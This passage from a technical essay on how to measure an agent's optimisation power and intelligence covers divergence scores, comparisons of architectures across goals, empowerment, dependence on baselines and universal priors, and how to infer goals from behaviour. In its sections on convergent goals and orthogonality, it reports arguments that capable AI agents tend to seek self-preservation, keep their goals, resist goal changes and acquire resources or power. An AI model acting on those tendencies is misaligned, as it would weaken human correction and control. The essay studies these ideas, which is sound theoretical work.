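0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

The same example shows that the measure isn't convex-linear. A probability of 0.7 is halfway between the default, which scores 0, and 0.9, which scores 0.74 bits. A convex-linear measure would therefore give it 0.37 bits, but this measure gives it only 0.13. So the score can't be calculated by assigning credit to each outcome and taking the average.

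The measure also corrects the mistake that came from using bits in the drinker example. With the three drinks equally likely by default, coffee for certain has an expected utility of 3. The smallest change from the default that gives the same expected utility is 0.14 bits, and it gives milk a probability of 1/6, coffee 1/3 and tea 1/2. The even gamble on milk or tea has an expected utility of 2, which is below the default average, so it gets a negative score.

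For the contest in the table, Garrabrant's measure gives the drinker 0.19 bits and the purist 0.12, the same ranking as the standard deviation gives. The two methods nearly always rank small gains alike, because for small gains the score is approximately proportional to the square of the ratio of the gain to the standard deviation. Unlike the standard deviation, the divergence has its own unit, the bit, but somebody still has to choose it as the measure of disturbance.

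In the example with two outcomes, D(p‖r) gives a score of 2.33 bits for raising the probability of the better outcome to 0.99, and an infinite score for making it certain. D(r‖p) gives 0.53 bits for a probability of 0.9 and exactly 1 bit for certainty, the same as the optimisation power of that result. But D(r‖p) also gives an infinite score to an agent whose performance can be matched only by using outcomes the default rules out.

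Losses need a separate rule, because a minimum over better distributions is 0 for any agent that does worse than the default. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure a loss by the smallest change to the achieved distribution that would restore the default's expected utility. Strict monotonicity holds only for gains, although they claim it for the combined measure. Suppose one policy gives the drinker milk with probability 1/3 and coffee with probability 2/3, for an expected utility of 2. Another gives milk with probability 0.51 and tea with probability 0.49, for 1.96. Both are below the default average of 2.33. Restoring that average takes a change of 0.047 bits for the first policy and only 0.025 bits for the second, so the worse policy gets the better score.

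They also mention an alternative for agents that deliberately make things worse. It measures a loss by the smallest change to the default that would do at least as badly. It depends on the achieved distribution only through its expected utility, so it restores strict monotonicity for losses too.

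## Comparing agents by shared goals or shared means

Optimisation power and normalised gains both score an agent on its own goal. But some goals are far easier than others, so the score depends partly on how easy the goal is. One alternative is to compare agents only on goals that both can pursue. Another is to compare them on means, such as energy and information, that nearly every goal requires.

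### An easy task and an impossible one

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and one with an impossible task. Both are retargetable, meaning someone can replace the agent's goal without changing the rest of it. The commenter asked whether an ideal measure should rate them equally, since they differ only in their utility functions, or rate the first higher, since it reaches its goal.

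A score of success must rank the first agent higher, but a score of ability must rank the two equally because they would swap results if they swapped tasks, so no single score can measure both. Optimisation power is a score of success. If half of all default outcomes count as success at the easy task, the first agent scores 1 bit. The second scores 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the one it got.

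The commenter concluded that utilities can be used to compare agents only if they have the same utility function. Another participant thought that the agent with the easy task probably did have more optimisation power, but conceded that such comparisons can be unfair. This participant still wanted a measure that stays the same under positive affine transformations of a single utility function. The commenter had assumed that this property was meant for comparing agents with different goals and saw little other use for it, since changing a function's units never changes which of two agents does better on it.

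That is true of rankings, but without this property the size of a score would depend on an arbitrary unit.

### Comparing architectures goal by goal

To measure ability, we can treat an architecture as a map F that takes a utility function u and produces a policy F(u). The two identical agents are then one architecture with two different inputs, so they get the same rating.

To compare F with another architecture G, we choose a set Y of utility functions that both accept. For each u in Y, we compare the average utility that F(u) and G(u) achieve in the same circumstances. Both averages are on the scale of u, so each comparison passes Suppes and Zinnes's test. F dominates G if it does at least as well on every function in Y and better on at least one. Whether F dominates G stays the same if we rescale the functions, even if we use a different factor for each. Impossible tasks don't affect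 the result either, because every architecture ties on them.

The table shows how many objects three architectures make per day when their goal is to make that object.

| Goal | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 900 | 800 | 600 |
| Staples | 5,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |

F dominates G, but neither F nor H dominates the other. If we add up the objects, H wins by 7,600 to 5,900. If we count staples in boxes of 1,000, F wins by 905 to 607. Ranking F against H therefore requires weights, just as Legg and Hutter's measure requires weights for its environments. A larger set of goals leaves more pairs unranked, since F would no longer dominate G if G did better on just one added goal.

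Another option is to compare each architecture with the best possible policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a competent agent this way in *General agents contain world models*. For every goal of up to n steps that the agent is given, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best policy reaches 50% of the time. Every agent meets this standard for an impossible goal, because the best achievable chance is 0.

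This definition needs no weights because it depends only on the agent's worst result, but for the same reason it heavily penalizes failure at nearly impossible goals. If the best policy succeeds one time in a million and the agent never does, δ must be 1, however well the agent does at every other goal.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a competent agent contains a model of its environment. An observer can offer the agent choices between two goals and use its decisions to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. The guaranteed accuracy improves as the goals get longer and as δ gets smaller. This helps explain why ability can carry over from one goal to another, since the same knowledge of the world is useful for both.

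### Equal skill at every goal

Hubinger (2020), in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, also treats a training procedure as a map from utility functions to AI models, and asks whether the procedure serves some goals better than others. The strategy-stealing assumption is that people with their own AI systems can copy whatever strategy a rival AI uses to gain influence. Hubinger imagines a system that follows the instructions of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but is much better at making money for Google than at improving the world. Pichai wants both, but all the resources could end up going to the goal that is easier to measure.

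Hubinger scores a model by comparing it with a quantilizer, which picks an action at random from the top fraction q of actions. With q = 0.1, this is roughly like drawing ten actions at random and taking the best. If a quantilizer with fraction q does as well as the model, the model scores −log₂ q bits. (Hubinger's definition uses the smallest fraction that does at least as well as the model, but it should use the largest, because any smaller fraction would also do at least as well.) A training procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing over a set of goals if its scores on those goals have a small standard deviation.

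A small standard deviation shows that a procedure's models have similar scores, but those scores may all be low. If all the models act at random, they all score 0 and the standard deviation is also 0.

Hubinger argues that these scores make easy and difficult goals comparable, because reaching the top 1% of actions should be equally easy for any goal. But two targets of equal size can differ greatly in difficulty, as subtraction and the logical formula do. Ties also cap the score on some easy tasks, as they did for the person who is happy watching television. Hubinger avoids this by requiring that a smaller fraction always yield higher expected utility. This requirement excludes both these easy tasks and impossible ones, so his measure cannot settle the commenter's example.

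The score also depends on which actions or policies are likely by default, and Hubinger suggested making simple policies more likely than complex ones. Kosoy replied that the scores then need a correction for the description complexity of the goal. Suppose an algorithm works equally well for every goal and takes 1,000 bits to write down, plus the bits needed to describe its goal. The whole program is 1,050 bits long with a 50-bit goal and 6,000 bits long with a 5,000-bit goal. If no other programs contribute much to the chance of doing as well, these lengths are also roughly its scores. Subtracting the complexity of the goal gives about 1,000 bits in both cases. Hubinger agreed with the correction, which also appears in Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence.

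Another commenter doubted that an algorithm with its goal written into the code should count as compatible with strategy-stealing, even if a small edit would make it compatible. A third suggested treating the difficulty of retargeting as a separate dimension. We would then record both how large a change to the system we allow and how well the changed system pursues its new goal.

### Systems whose goal cannot be removed

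A mouse has no obvious place where an experimenter could insert a new utility function. In *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor (2025) questions what final goals a mouse brain has. She suggests it may store something more like a value for each situation, learned from experience and shaped by evolution. Such values mix what the mouse wants as an end with what is useful for getting it.

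Taylor uses a small example to show why we cannot edit these values freely. An agent at "start" can move to "left" or "right" and then stays there forever. We can give "left" and "right" any values, but the value of "start" must equal the larger of the two. If "left" is worth 3 and "right" is worth 1, then "start" is worth 3. If we raise "right" to 5, we must also raise "start" to 5, or an agent choosing whether to go to "start" will undervalue it. A change that ignores this constraint can make the agent less competent as well as change its goal.

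An experimenter can train a mouse to press a lever for food, but the mouse still wants the food. Such a test uses a common reward and covers only tasks that a mouse will perform for it. A more capable agent might resist a new goal. Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents usually have a reason to prevent changes to their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve those goals if they keep them.

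One of Taylor's commenters proposed measuring intelligence by the range of goal states a system can successfully steer towards. Taylor thought this was close to her own view, but asked whether a paperclip maker can steer towards a world with few paperclips. If the paperclip maker consists of a goal module and a separate planner, the planner could steer towards that world even though the whole agent never would. Without that division, it isn't clear which goal states the range includes.

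### Success at the means that most goals need

Taylor therefore suggests measuring intelligence first and looking for goals afterwards. She offers a definition that she calls rough: "An agent is intelligent to the extent it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals." These goals are means that serve most final goals. "Tends to" refers to results across many environments, so an agent doesn't lose credit for bad luck in one.

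Her argument starts from two very capable machines, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. The paperclip maker is not stupid for producing few staples. Both machines would harness energy, perhaps from stars, and expand through the universe, differing mainly in what they eventually manufactured. We can therefore compare them on what they have in common, such as harnessing energy. A joule is the same amount of energy for both, so the comparison does not depend on the scale of either utility function.

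The idea of shared means goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to do certain things, such as improve themselves, unless somebody explicitly counteracts these tendencies. Bostrom's list of shared means includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that still exists next year can keep working towards its goals, whatever they are. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

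A simple example shows why many goals favour the same means. Suppose an agent chooses between a left door, which leads to one outcome, and a right door, which leads to a choice of three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the best one is behind the right door three times out of four. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, cite a more general result that if the agent can observe its environment fully, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. "Most" depends on how we count reward functions, just as the three-quarters figure depends on treating all rankings as equally likely.

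Taylor's definition still requires weights. One agent may gather more energy and another more information, and combining energy and information into one score raises the same problem as combining Rawls's primary goods into a single index. We can avoid weights only when one agent gathers more of every means.

Means are also useful only if the agent eventually uses them. A paperclip maker that stores energy forever has more of it than one that uses some to make paperclips, but it has failed at its goal. Sometimes an agent does better by giving up some of its means. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests a part of its brain that it no longer needs. By Taylor's definition, it has become less intelligent.

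### Freedom of action as a single measure

In the comments, Taylor names two related proposals, empowerment and causal entropic forces. Each replaces the list of means with one general quantity, the agent's ability to bring about many different futures. *Empowerment* (2013) defines the first as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later:

empowerment = max I(A; S).

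Here A is the action, S is the later sensor state, and I(A; S) is the average number of bits that S reveals about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions. If each action fully determines its result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so eight results give 3 bits. If the agent's actions don't affect S, empowerment is 0.

Duplicate actions don't affect empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks among them uniformly, the resulting state carries only about 0.08 bits of information about the action. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can reliably choose between two states. For the same reason, a second button for tea would not change the drinker's empowerment, although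 it changed the average over policies.

Empowerment also links shared means to shared goals. An agent that can reliably bring about any of N distinct end states has at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. Singling out one of N equally likely goals also takes log₂ N bits of information, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures empowerment over a whole period so that the two quantities are comparable.

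But somebody has to decide which differences between futures count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor to select the relevant parts of the future state. If the sensor registers only paperclips, a machine whose actions affect only staples has no empowerment.

Empowerment also describes an agent's position more than its skill, because it is a maximum over all possible ways of acting, including ones the agent would never think of. A novice flying an aircraft has as much empowerment as an expert with the same controls and instruments. To get closer to Taylor's idea, we would have to measure how well an agent moves from positions with little empowerment to positions with more.

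Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a physical version of the idea in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They applied a force that pushes a system towards states with more possible futures, and found that tool use and social cooperation can emerge in simple physical systems. This shows that keeping options open can produce behaviour that looks intelligent, but not that intelligent agents generally work this way, because they built the force into their models.

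### Impatience and self-destruction

Suppose two machines can each make 10 paperclips today, or build a solar panel today and make 30 paperclips tomorrow. The first values tomorrow's paperclips at 90% of today's, so waiting is worth 27 of today's paperclips and it builds the panel. The second values them at 20%, so waiting is worth only 6 and it makes the 10 immediately. Each choice is correct for that machine's preferences, and the same planning program could make both. A comparison of architectures would therefore treat the two machines as equally able.

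Taylor accepts that her definition treats patient and impatient agents differently. She says a very impatient agent would probably be relatively unintelligent because it neglects means such as energy. More patience should usually bring more intelligence, but only up to a point, since an extremely patient agent might devote too many resources to unlikely ways of preventing the heat death of the universe.

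An agent that wants to die as fast as possible is a harder case. Taylor calls its goal especially unintelligent, since anyone who pursues it will tend to fail at the convergent goals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions similar exceptions, such as the goal of using as few resources as possible. Rating these agents low makes sense for predicting how much they will affect the world in the long run, but less sense for measuring their skill. If guards protect the agent that wants to die, it may have to study them and find a way past. A cleverer agent would succeed sooner, and so would have less time to acquire anything.

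### Single-step tasks

One commenter objected that Omohundro's drives concern games with many turns, in which an agent can acquire something now and use it later. The commenter argued that intelligence is a property of an agent playing any game, and that most games have a single turn. The commenter concluded that the pursuit of convergent goals should be a theorem about intelligent agents rather than the definition of intelligence.

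Taylor replied that games with many turns matter more, since achievements such as inventing a new technology take many steps. She granted that answering a mathematics question might be a single-turn task. But measuring accuracy on that task would rate a system that deliberately gives wrong answers as unintelligent, and she wanted a measure that also works for systems whose goals differ from ours. She thought there might be a measure for such a system if it can be intelligent in a single turn, but she did not offer one.

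Her concern about accuracy is sound. A system that is guessing is as unlikely to get 100 yes-or-no questions all wrong as to get them all right. But the example shows that we can recognise competence where there are no resources to gather, so her definition leaves out part of what people mean by intelligence.

Two sources give some support for treating longer tasks differently. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach in one step without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities in its environment. In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, Wissner-Gross likewise says that the maximisation of future freedom exists only over an extended period. These are reasons to study long tasks, but they do not show that single-step competence isn't intelligence.

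### Whether intelligence and goals are independent

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory for a complex goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

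Comparing architectures on shared goals partly builds the independence of ability and goals into the method. Ability belongs to the map F, and the goal is an input to it, so replacing the goal leaves the ability unchanged. We still have to find out how many goals an architecture accepts and how evenly it performs on them. Hubinger's system, for example, accepts both making money and improving the world as goals, but is better at making money. This approach cannot test the thesis for a mouse unless somebody finds a way to replace the mouse's goals.

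By Taylor's definition, intelligence depends on the goal. An agent that is impatient or wants to die is less intelligent, even if it plans perfectly. Bostrom's thesis would be weaker under this definition, but these cases do not refute it, because he uses "intelligence" to mean planning skill. His companion claim is a prediction that skilled planners with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. It would become close to a tautology if intelligence meant success at acquiring those means.

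Taylor is more interested in whether some goals make agents unusually intelligent. She imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics and want to arrange matter in certain patterns. Unknown to them, some of these patterns are working quantum computers. Agents that want the quantum computer patterns would gain far more power than other Newtonian agents, although their goals look no more special under Newtonian physics. Taylor admits the example is a little weird, since it requires agents that never correct their physics. She suggests a less contrived version, in which agents that like varied and interesting arrangements of matter are more likely to stumble on quantum effects. She writes that there may be a universal architecture in which no goal has such an advantage, but that it would be difficult to find.

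## Whether the baseline can be chosen impartially

Every proposal so far replaces the missing unit of utility with a set of probabilities or weights. Measuring optimisation power requires a default distribution over outcomes, levin's score counts actions or policies, Legg and Hutter weight environments, and ranking architectures usually requires weights for goals. If an analyst can choose these numbers freely, ranking two agents is as arbitrary as it was when the analyst could rescale their utilities.

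### Splitting and merging actions

Suppose the staple maker has four actions and picks the second best. Two of the four are at least as good as its choice, so Levin's score gives it 1 bit. The table shows how listing the same actions more finely or coarsely changes the score.

| How the actions are listed | At least as good as the choice | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate actions | 2 of 4 | 1.00 |
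| The two poor actions merged into one | 2 of 3 | 0.58 |
| The worst action split into 5 near-copies | 2 of 8 | 2.00 |
| The worst action split into 61 near-copies | 2 of 64 | 5.00 |
| The best action split into 5 near-copies | 6 of 8 | 0.42 |

A near-copy might be pressing the same useless button with a different finger. The staple maker does the same thing in every row, but a rival that picks the best of three actions, which scores 1.58 bits, scores higher than the staple maker in the first row and lower in the third. Mennen raised this objection, and levin agreed that it had no solid solution. One idea was to use the length of the shortest proof that an action leads to a given utility.

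A default distribution over outcomes avoids the problem because near-copies of an outcome can split the original's probability, as the two tea buttons could, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

### The same taco in two places

A critic in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Suppose the default chance of having a taco within the hour is one in four in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert. Getting the taco then scores 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. If we use one set of probabilities for both places, the two scores are equal, although getting a taco in the desert takes far more work.

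The critic thought that finding the right default was essentially the whole problem. To know how much less likely someone is to get a taco in the desert, we must already know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the score was meant to measure.

"In Berkeley" is also only one way to describe the situation. If the person is standing at the counter of a taco shop with money in hand, the default chance of getting a taco may be 90%, and getting one counts for 0.15 bits. Each further fact changes the default, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding facts. Once we include what the person is about to do, the chance is 100% and the taco counts for 0 bits.

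### Forgetting the agent

Garrett Baker, another commenter, objected to the whole approach because it implies that nothing would be an optimiser if you knew everything. He argued that learning how an agent works should not make its behaviour any less optimised, and that an optimisation algorithm still counts as one even when its programmer knows where it will end up.

Altair replied that the score measures how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, even when we know there is one. An observer who knows about the optimiser won't be surprised by what it does, but that knowledge does not change the score.

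Another participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room has a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits by tidying it. Learning more about the robot doesn't change the score, but becoming more confident that the room would otherwise stay messy raises it, to 12 bits if the chance falls to 1/4096.

Full knowledge makes the score useless. Someone who knew exactly what would happen in the room without the robot would put the default probability of tidiness at 0 or 1, and the robot would score either infinitely many bits or none. The participant also suggested a controlled experiment, in which someone sets up the same messy room twice and puts the robot in only once. Repeating this many times would give a frequency that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. But the experimenter must still decide how much the rooms may vary, because identical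 rooms would all turn out the same way unless the outcome were partly random.

Altair's reply also assumes that we can remove the agent and keep everything else. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, doubts that there is a general way to do this. He discusses an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The baseline is a friend who turns at random at each junction. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route works, the random friend arrives with probability 1/59,049, so arriving scores about 16 bits. But Yudkowsky doesn't believe that his friend turns at random. If he is 99% sure they will arrive, arriving scores about 0.01 bits under his actual beliefs.

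Constructing the baseline requires setting aside what we know about the friend's competence while keeping what we know about the roads, the car and the airport. Demski suspects that an algorithm for this would need an "agency detector" to identify what to set aside. He therefore regards the score as a check on agents we have already located, not as a way to locate them.

This matters less for comparing the paperclip maker with the staple maker, because we already know where both machines are. But where we draw the circle still affects the score. Suppose the robot's owner would tidy the room half the time without the robot. If we remove only the robot, the default probability is 1/2 and the robot scores 1 bit. If we also remove the owner, the default probability returns to 1/2048 and the robot scores 11 bits.

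### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They describe an agent as a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts to what it senses. An observer must make a separate commitment to decide whether a system meets each condition, and the paper calls these four commitments a reference frame.

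The boundary of a system can be drawn in more than one place. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is wielding can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a system originates its own actions can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. A fixed rule that gives a different action for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

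*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection is too strong, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, and anyone who knows the frame can check a claim about speed. But physicists can also convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames rigorously and offer no conversion rules, so two observers who score an agent in different frames can't reconcile their results.

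They also leave open how to choose a frame. One option is to choose the frame with the most predictive power. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) likewise treats attributions of agency as modelling choices made for their predictive power. Predictive power could help us decide where an agent's boundary lies, but it doesn't give us a baseline, because the most predictive account of the drive to the airport includes the friend's competence, which the baseline has to leave out.

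### Changing the universal machine

Legg and Hutter's score seems to need fewer judgements of this kind, since the only choice left is the universal machine that runs the programs (roughly, the programming language). But Hibbard found that a contrived machine can bias the score, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can reverse the ranking almost completely.

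They call a set of weights a universal prior if every environment in their class, which contains all the computable ones, has a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. Their main tool is mixing such a prior with a single environment. For example, we can multiply all the weights by 0.01 and then add 0.99 to the weight of any one environment. Every weight is still positive and the total is still at most 1, so the result is another universal prior.

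This is enough to make AIXI, the agent with the highest score, look stupid. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. We choose an environment where going left first brings a reward of 0 forever and any other first action brings a reward of 1 forever, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

An AIXI designed for the new weights would not go left. Each universal prior has its own AIXI, which gets the top score under that prior. But Leike and Hutter also constructed priors that make AIXI itself behave badly.

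The first is the indifference prior, for an agent that has two actions and maximizes reward over only its first m steps. The new machine reads the first m bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All keys are equally likely, so the rest of the program is equally likely to receive either action, whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The construction is unnatural, since the machine has no programs of m bits or fewer.

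The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any computable policy we like, such as doing nothing. It puts a large weight on an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives no more reward once the agent deviates. An agent that never deviates gets no evidence against this environment, because its observations would be equally likely in a normal one. In one version, this environment has a probability of about 99%, so deviating is worth at most 0.0099. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does the same and earns a third of the possible reward, though random guessing would earn half.

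An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under the original weights. The chosen policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under the dogmatic weights, even if it does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They attribute its failures to too little exploration, which leaves the agent stuck with its initial bias. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, instead blames the subjectivity of claims about AIXI on the way the theory separates the agent from its environment.

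One response is to allow only natural universal machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist. We could instead require short translations to and from a reference machine, but then we have to choose the reference machine.

Another response is to drop the weights and look only for dominance, which was enough to rank two of the architectures that made paperclips and staples. But Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy in some environment, there is another environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

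### What a constant can hide

Kosoy claims that her measure of goal-directed intelligence largely avoids this dependence. The measure is roughly the length of the shortest program that does as well as the agent, minus the complexity of the agent's goal and beliefs. Changing the universal machine alters each term by at most a constant, so the score also changes by at most a constant.

The Legg-Hutter score lacks this stability because it uses description lengths as exponents. Adding seven bits to an environment's description divides its weight by 128, which can easily reverse the ranking of two agents. Leike and Hutter calculate that ordinary programs need about seven extra bits to run on the machine behind the dogmatic prior in the 0.01 example.

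Kosoy claims that switching between two given machines changes every agent's score by at most the same constant, but that constant may be thousands of bits. Suppose A scores 300 bits and B scores 250. On another machine, a command of a few bits may run A's entire program, so A's score would fall to almost nothing while B's might hardly change. A 50-bit lead is therefore secure only if neither score can shift by as much as 25 bits.

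The constant makes no difference for a policy with an infinite score. Kosoy calls such policies perfectly goal-directed and notes that they don't depend on the choice of machine. But she notes that no computer could run one, so every agent anyone can build has a finite score.

### Random goals

We could also average an architecture's results over random goals, but "random" has no single meaning here. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated this problem in 1889 with a random chord of a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how we pick the chord.

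The same thing happens with goals. Suppose each goal is to cut a square steel sheet of a particular size, up to 2 metres on a side. Architecture F succeeds 90% of the time when the side is under 1 metre and 50% of the time when it is longer, while G succeeds 65% of the time at every size. If all side lengths are equally likely, half of the sheets have sides under 1 metre, and F succeeds more often than G, at 70%. If all areas are equally likely, only a quarter of the sheets are that small, and F's success rate drops to 60%, below G's.

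In *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, Taylor hopes to avoid a "relativist pluralism of intelligence measures" by comparing agents on the means that serve most goals. But which means those are also depends on how we count the goals.

### What would settle the choice

A baseline fixed by physics would be the most impartial, but physical laws do not seem to supply one. *Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that describing something as an agent means ignoring some of the physical links between it and the rest of the world. A person pushing a piston can compress a gas, and so can wind driving air down a mountain. The laws describe both cases in the same way and don't specify which links to ignore.

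A participant in the 2023 discussion hoped to use the description complexity of physical states instead. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about it, so optimisation could be defined as a fall in complexity. This definition would not depend on the observer's beliefs, but it would also ignore the agent's goal, so someone who melts ice for a drink would count as optimising in reverse.

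Another participant suggested measuring from what would happen if the agent did nothing. A person who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 would then get more credit than one who already had $1,000,000 and did nothing. This is reasonable when doing nothing is harmless and easy to identify. But a pilot who does nothing during a landing may crash, so even a poor pilot would look impressive. Also, if doing nothing has only one possible result, it gives us a zero point but no spread to use as a unit, and the probability of doing as well by default is always 0 or 1.

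People could agree on a convention that sets both the zero and the unit, but their agreement would not make it impartial. One candidate is to use a symmetric universal machine, on which agents that ignore rewards score 0. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* argues that, on a certain machine, two agents can both score 0 even though one in some sense strictly outperforms the other.

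People who can't agree on one baseline might still agree on a short list of baselines, and rank one agent above another only if it scores higher on every baseline in the list. The list has to be short, since a list of all computable environments would leave every pair of agents unranked. The tidying robot, for example, scores 1 bit or 11 depending on whether we remove its owner. An agent that scores 12 bits on both baselines ranks above the robot, but one that scores 5 on both ranks neither above nor below it.

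## Why recognising an agent requires expectations about its goals

Scoring the tidying robot requires a baseline and the knowledge that its goal is a tidy room. Often we don't know a system's goal. A biologist watching an unfamiliar animal, or an engineer testing a program that somebody else trained, may have to infer whether the system has a goal and what it is. Every system's behaviour maximises some utility function, so the existence of such a function doesn't show that the system has a goal.

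### Everything maximises something

Any system perfectly maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what it does and 0 to anything else it could have done. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°, and a rock whose goal might be to convince all observers that it is a rock. A function that gives every outcome the same utility is even less informative, since all possible behaviour maximises it.

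Even the diner who paid a penny to swap pizza slices in a circle can be described as maximising a utility function. No utility function over slices fits those choices, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole sequences of trades, a utility function can give its highest value to the sequence in which the diner pays a penny and gets the original slice back. To call the diner irrational, we have to assume that they care only about the slice and the money they end up with, which is an assumption about their goals. Even that kind of assumption doesn't exclude the rock, because a rock at the bottom of a hill maximises a function that depends only on where it ends up.

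In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a general version of this result. Their observer already knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, so observing more behaviour would not help. The observer interprets the system by attributing to it beliefs about its surroundings and a goal, which is an event whose probability the system tries to maximise. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is an interpretation in which that behaviour is the only optimal one, because the system believes that doing anything else would immediately end its chance of success.

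Every system behaves optimally for some goal, so we can't recognise agents by that alone. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". To recognise agents, we therefore need to consider some goals more likely than others.

### What one observation can show

Suppose an explorer on another planet finds a box with a dial that can point to any of N = 1,000 positions. Either the wind spins the dial, so that each position has probability 1/N, or an agent inside always turns the dial to its favourite position. The evidence ratio of a reading is its probability if there is an agent, divided by its probability if there is only wind. By Bayes' theorem, the explorer should multiply the prior odds of an agent by this ratio.

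The agent hypothesis makes no predictions until the explorer adds a prior over utility functions, which gives the probabilities of the agent's possible goals before the explorer sees it act. Let w be the prior probability that the agent's favourite is the position now on the dial. Then

evidence ratio = w / (1/N) = wN.

If every position is equally likely to be the favourite, w is 1/N and the ratio is 1. A dial pointing to 417 is then no evidence of an agent, even one that always gets what it wants. The same is true of a less skilful agent if all rankings of the positions are equally likely. Position 417 is as likely as any other to be the agent's first choice, its second or its last, so the reading has probability 1/N whatever the agent's skill.

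Suppose the explorer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent would prefer the top position. A reading there has a ratio of 100, which raises the odds of an agent from 1:1,000 to 1:10. If the other 999 positions share the remaining 90% equally, a reading at any of them has a ratio of about 0.9 and counts slightly against an agent. Since the values of w add up to 1, the ratio always averages exactly 1 when only the wind turns the dial. An observer who treats some outcomes as evidence for an agent must therefore treat others as evidence against one.

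### Goals that last

Suppose the explorer returns later and the dial points to 417 again. The wind would produce k readings of 417 with probability 1/N^k. If an agent has a single lasting goal, and all positions are equally likely to be that goal, the probability is 1/N, because every reading after the first must match it. The evidence ratio in favour of the agent is therefore N^(k−1), which is 1,000 for two readings and a million for three.

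This is strong evidence, even though the prior favours no position. The prior does favour goals that last, however. An agent that picks a new favourite position at random before each reading would produce the same readings as the wind. The table compares four assumptions. In the third row, the goal has a 1% chance of lasting from one reading to the next, and otherwise the agent picks a new one at random.

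| Assumption about the goal | One reading | Two the same | Three the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random goal each time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One random goal that lasts | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
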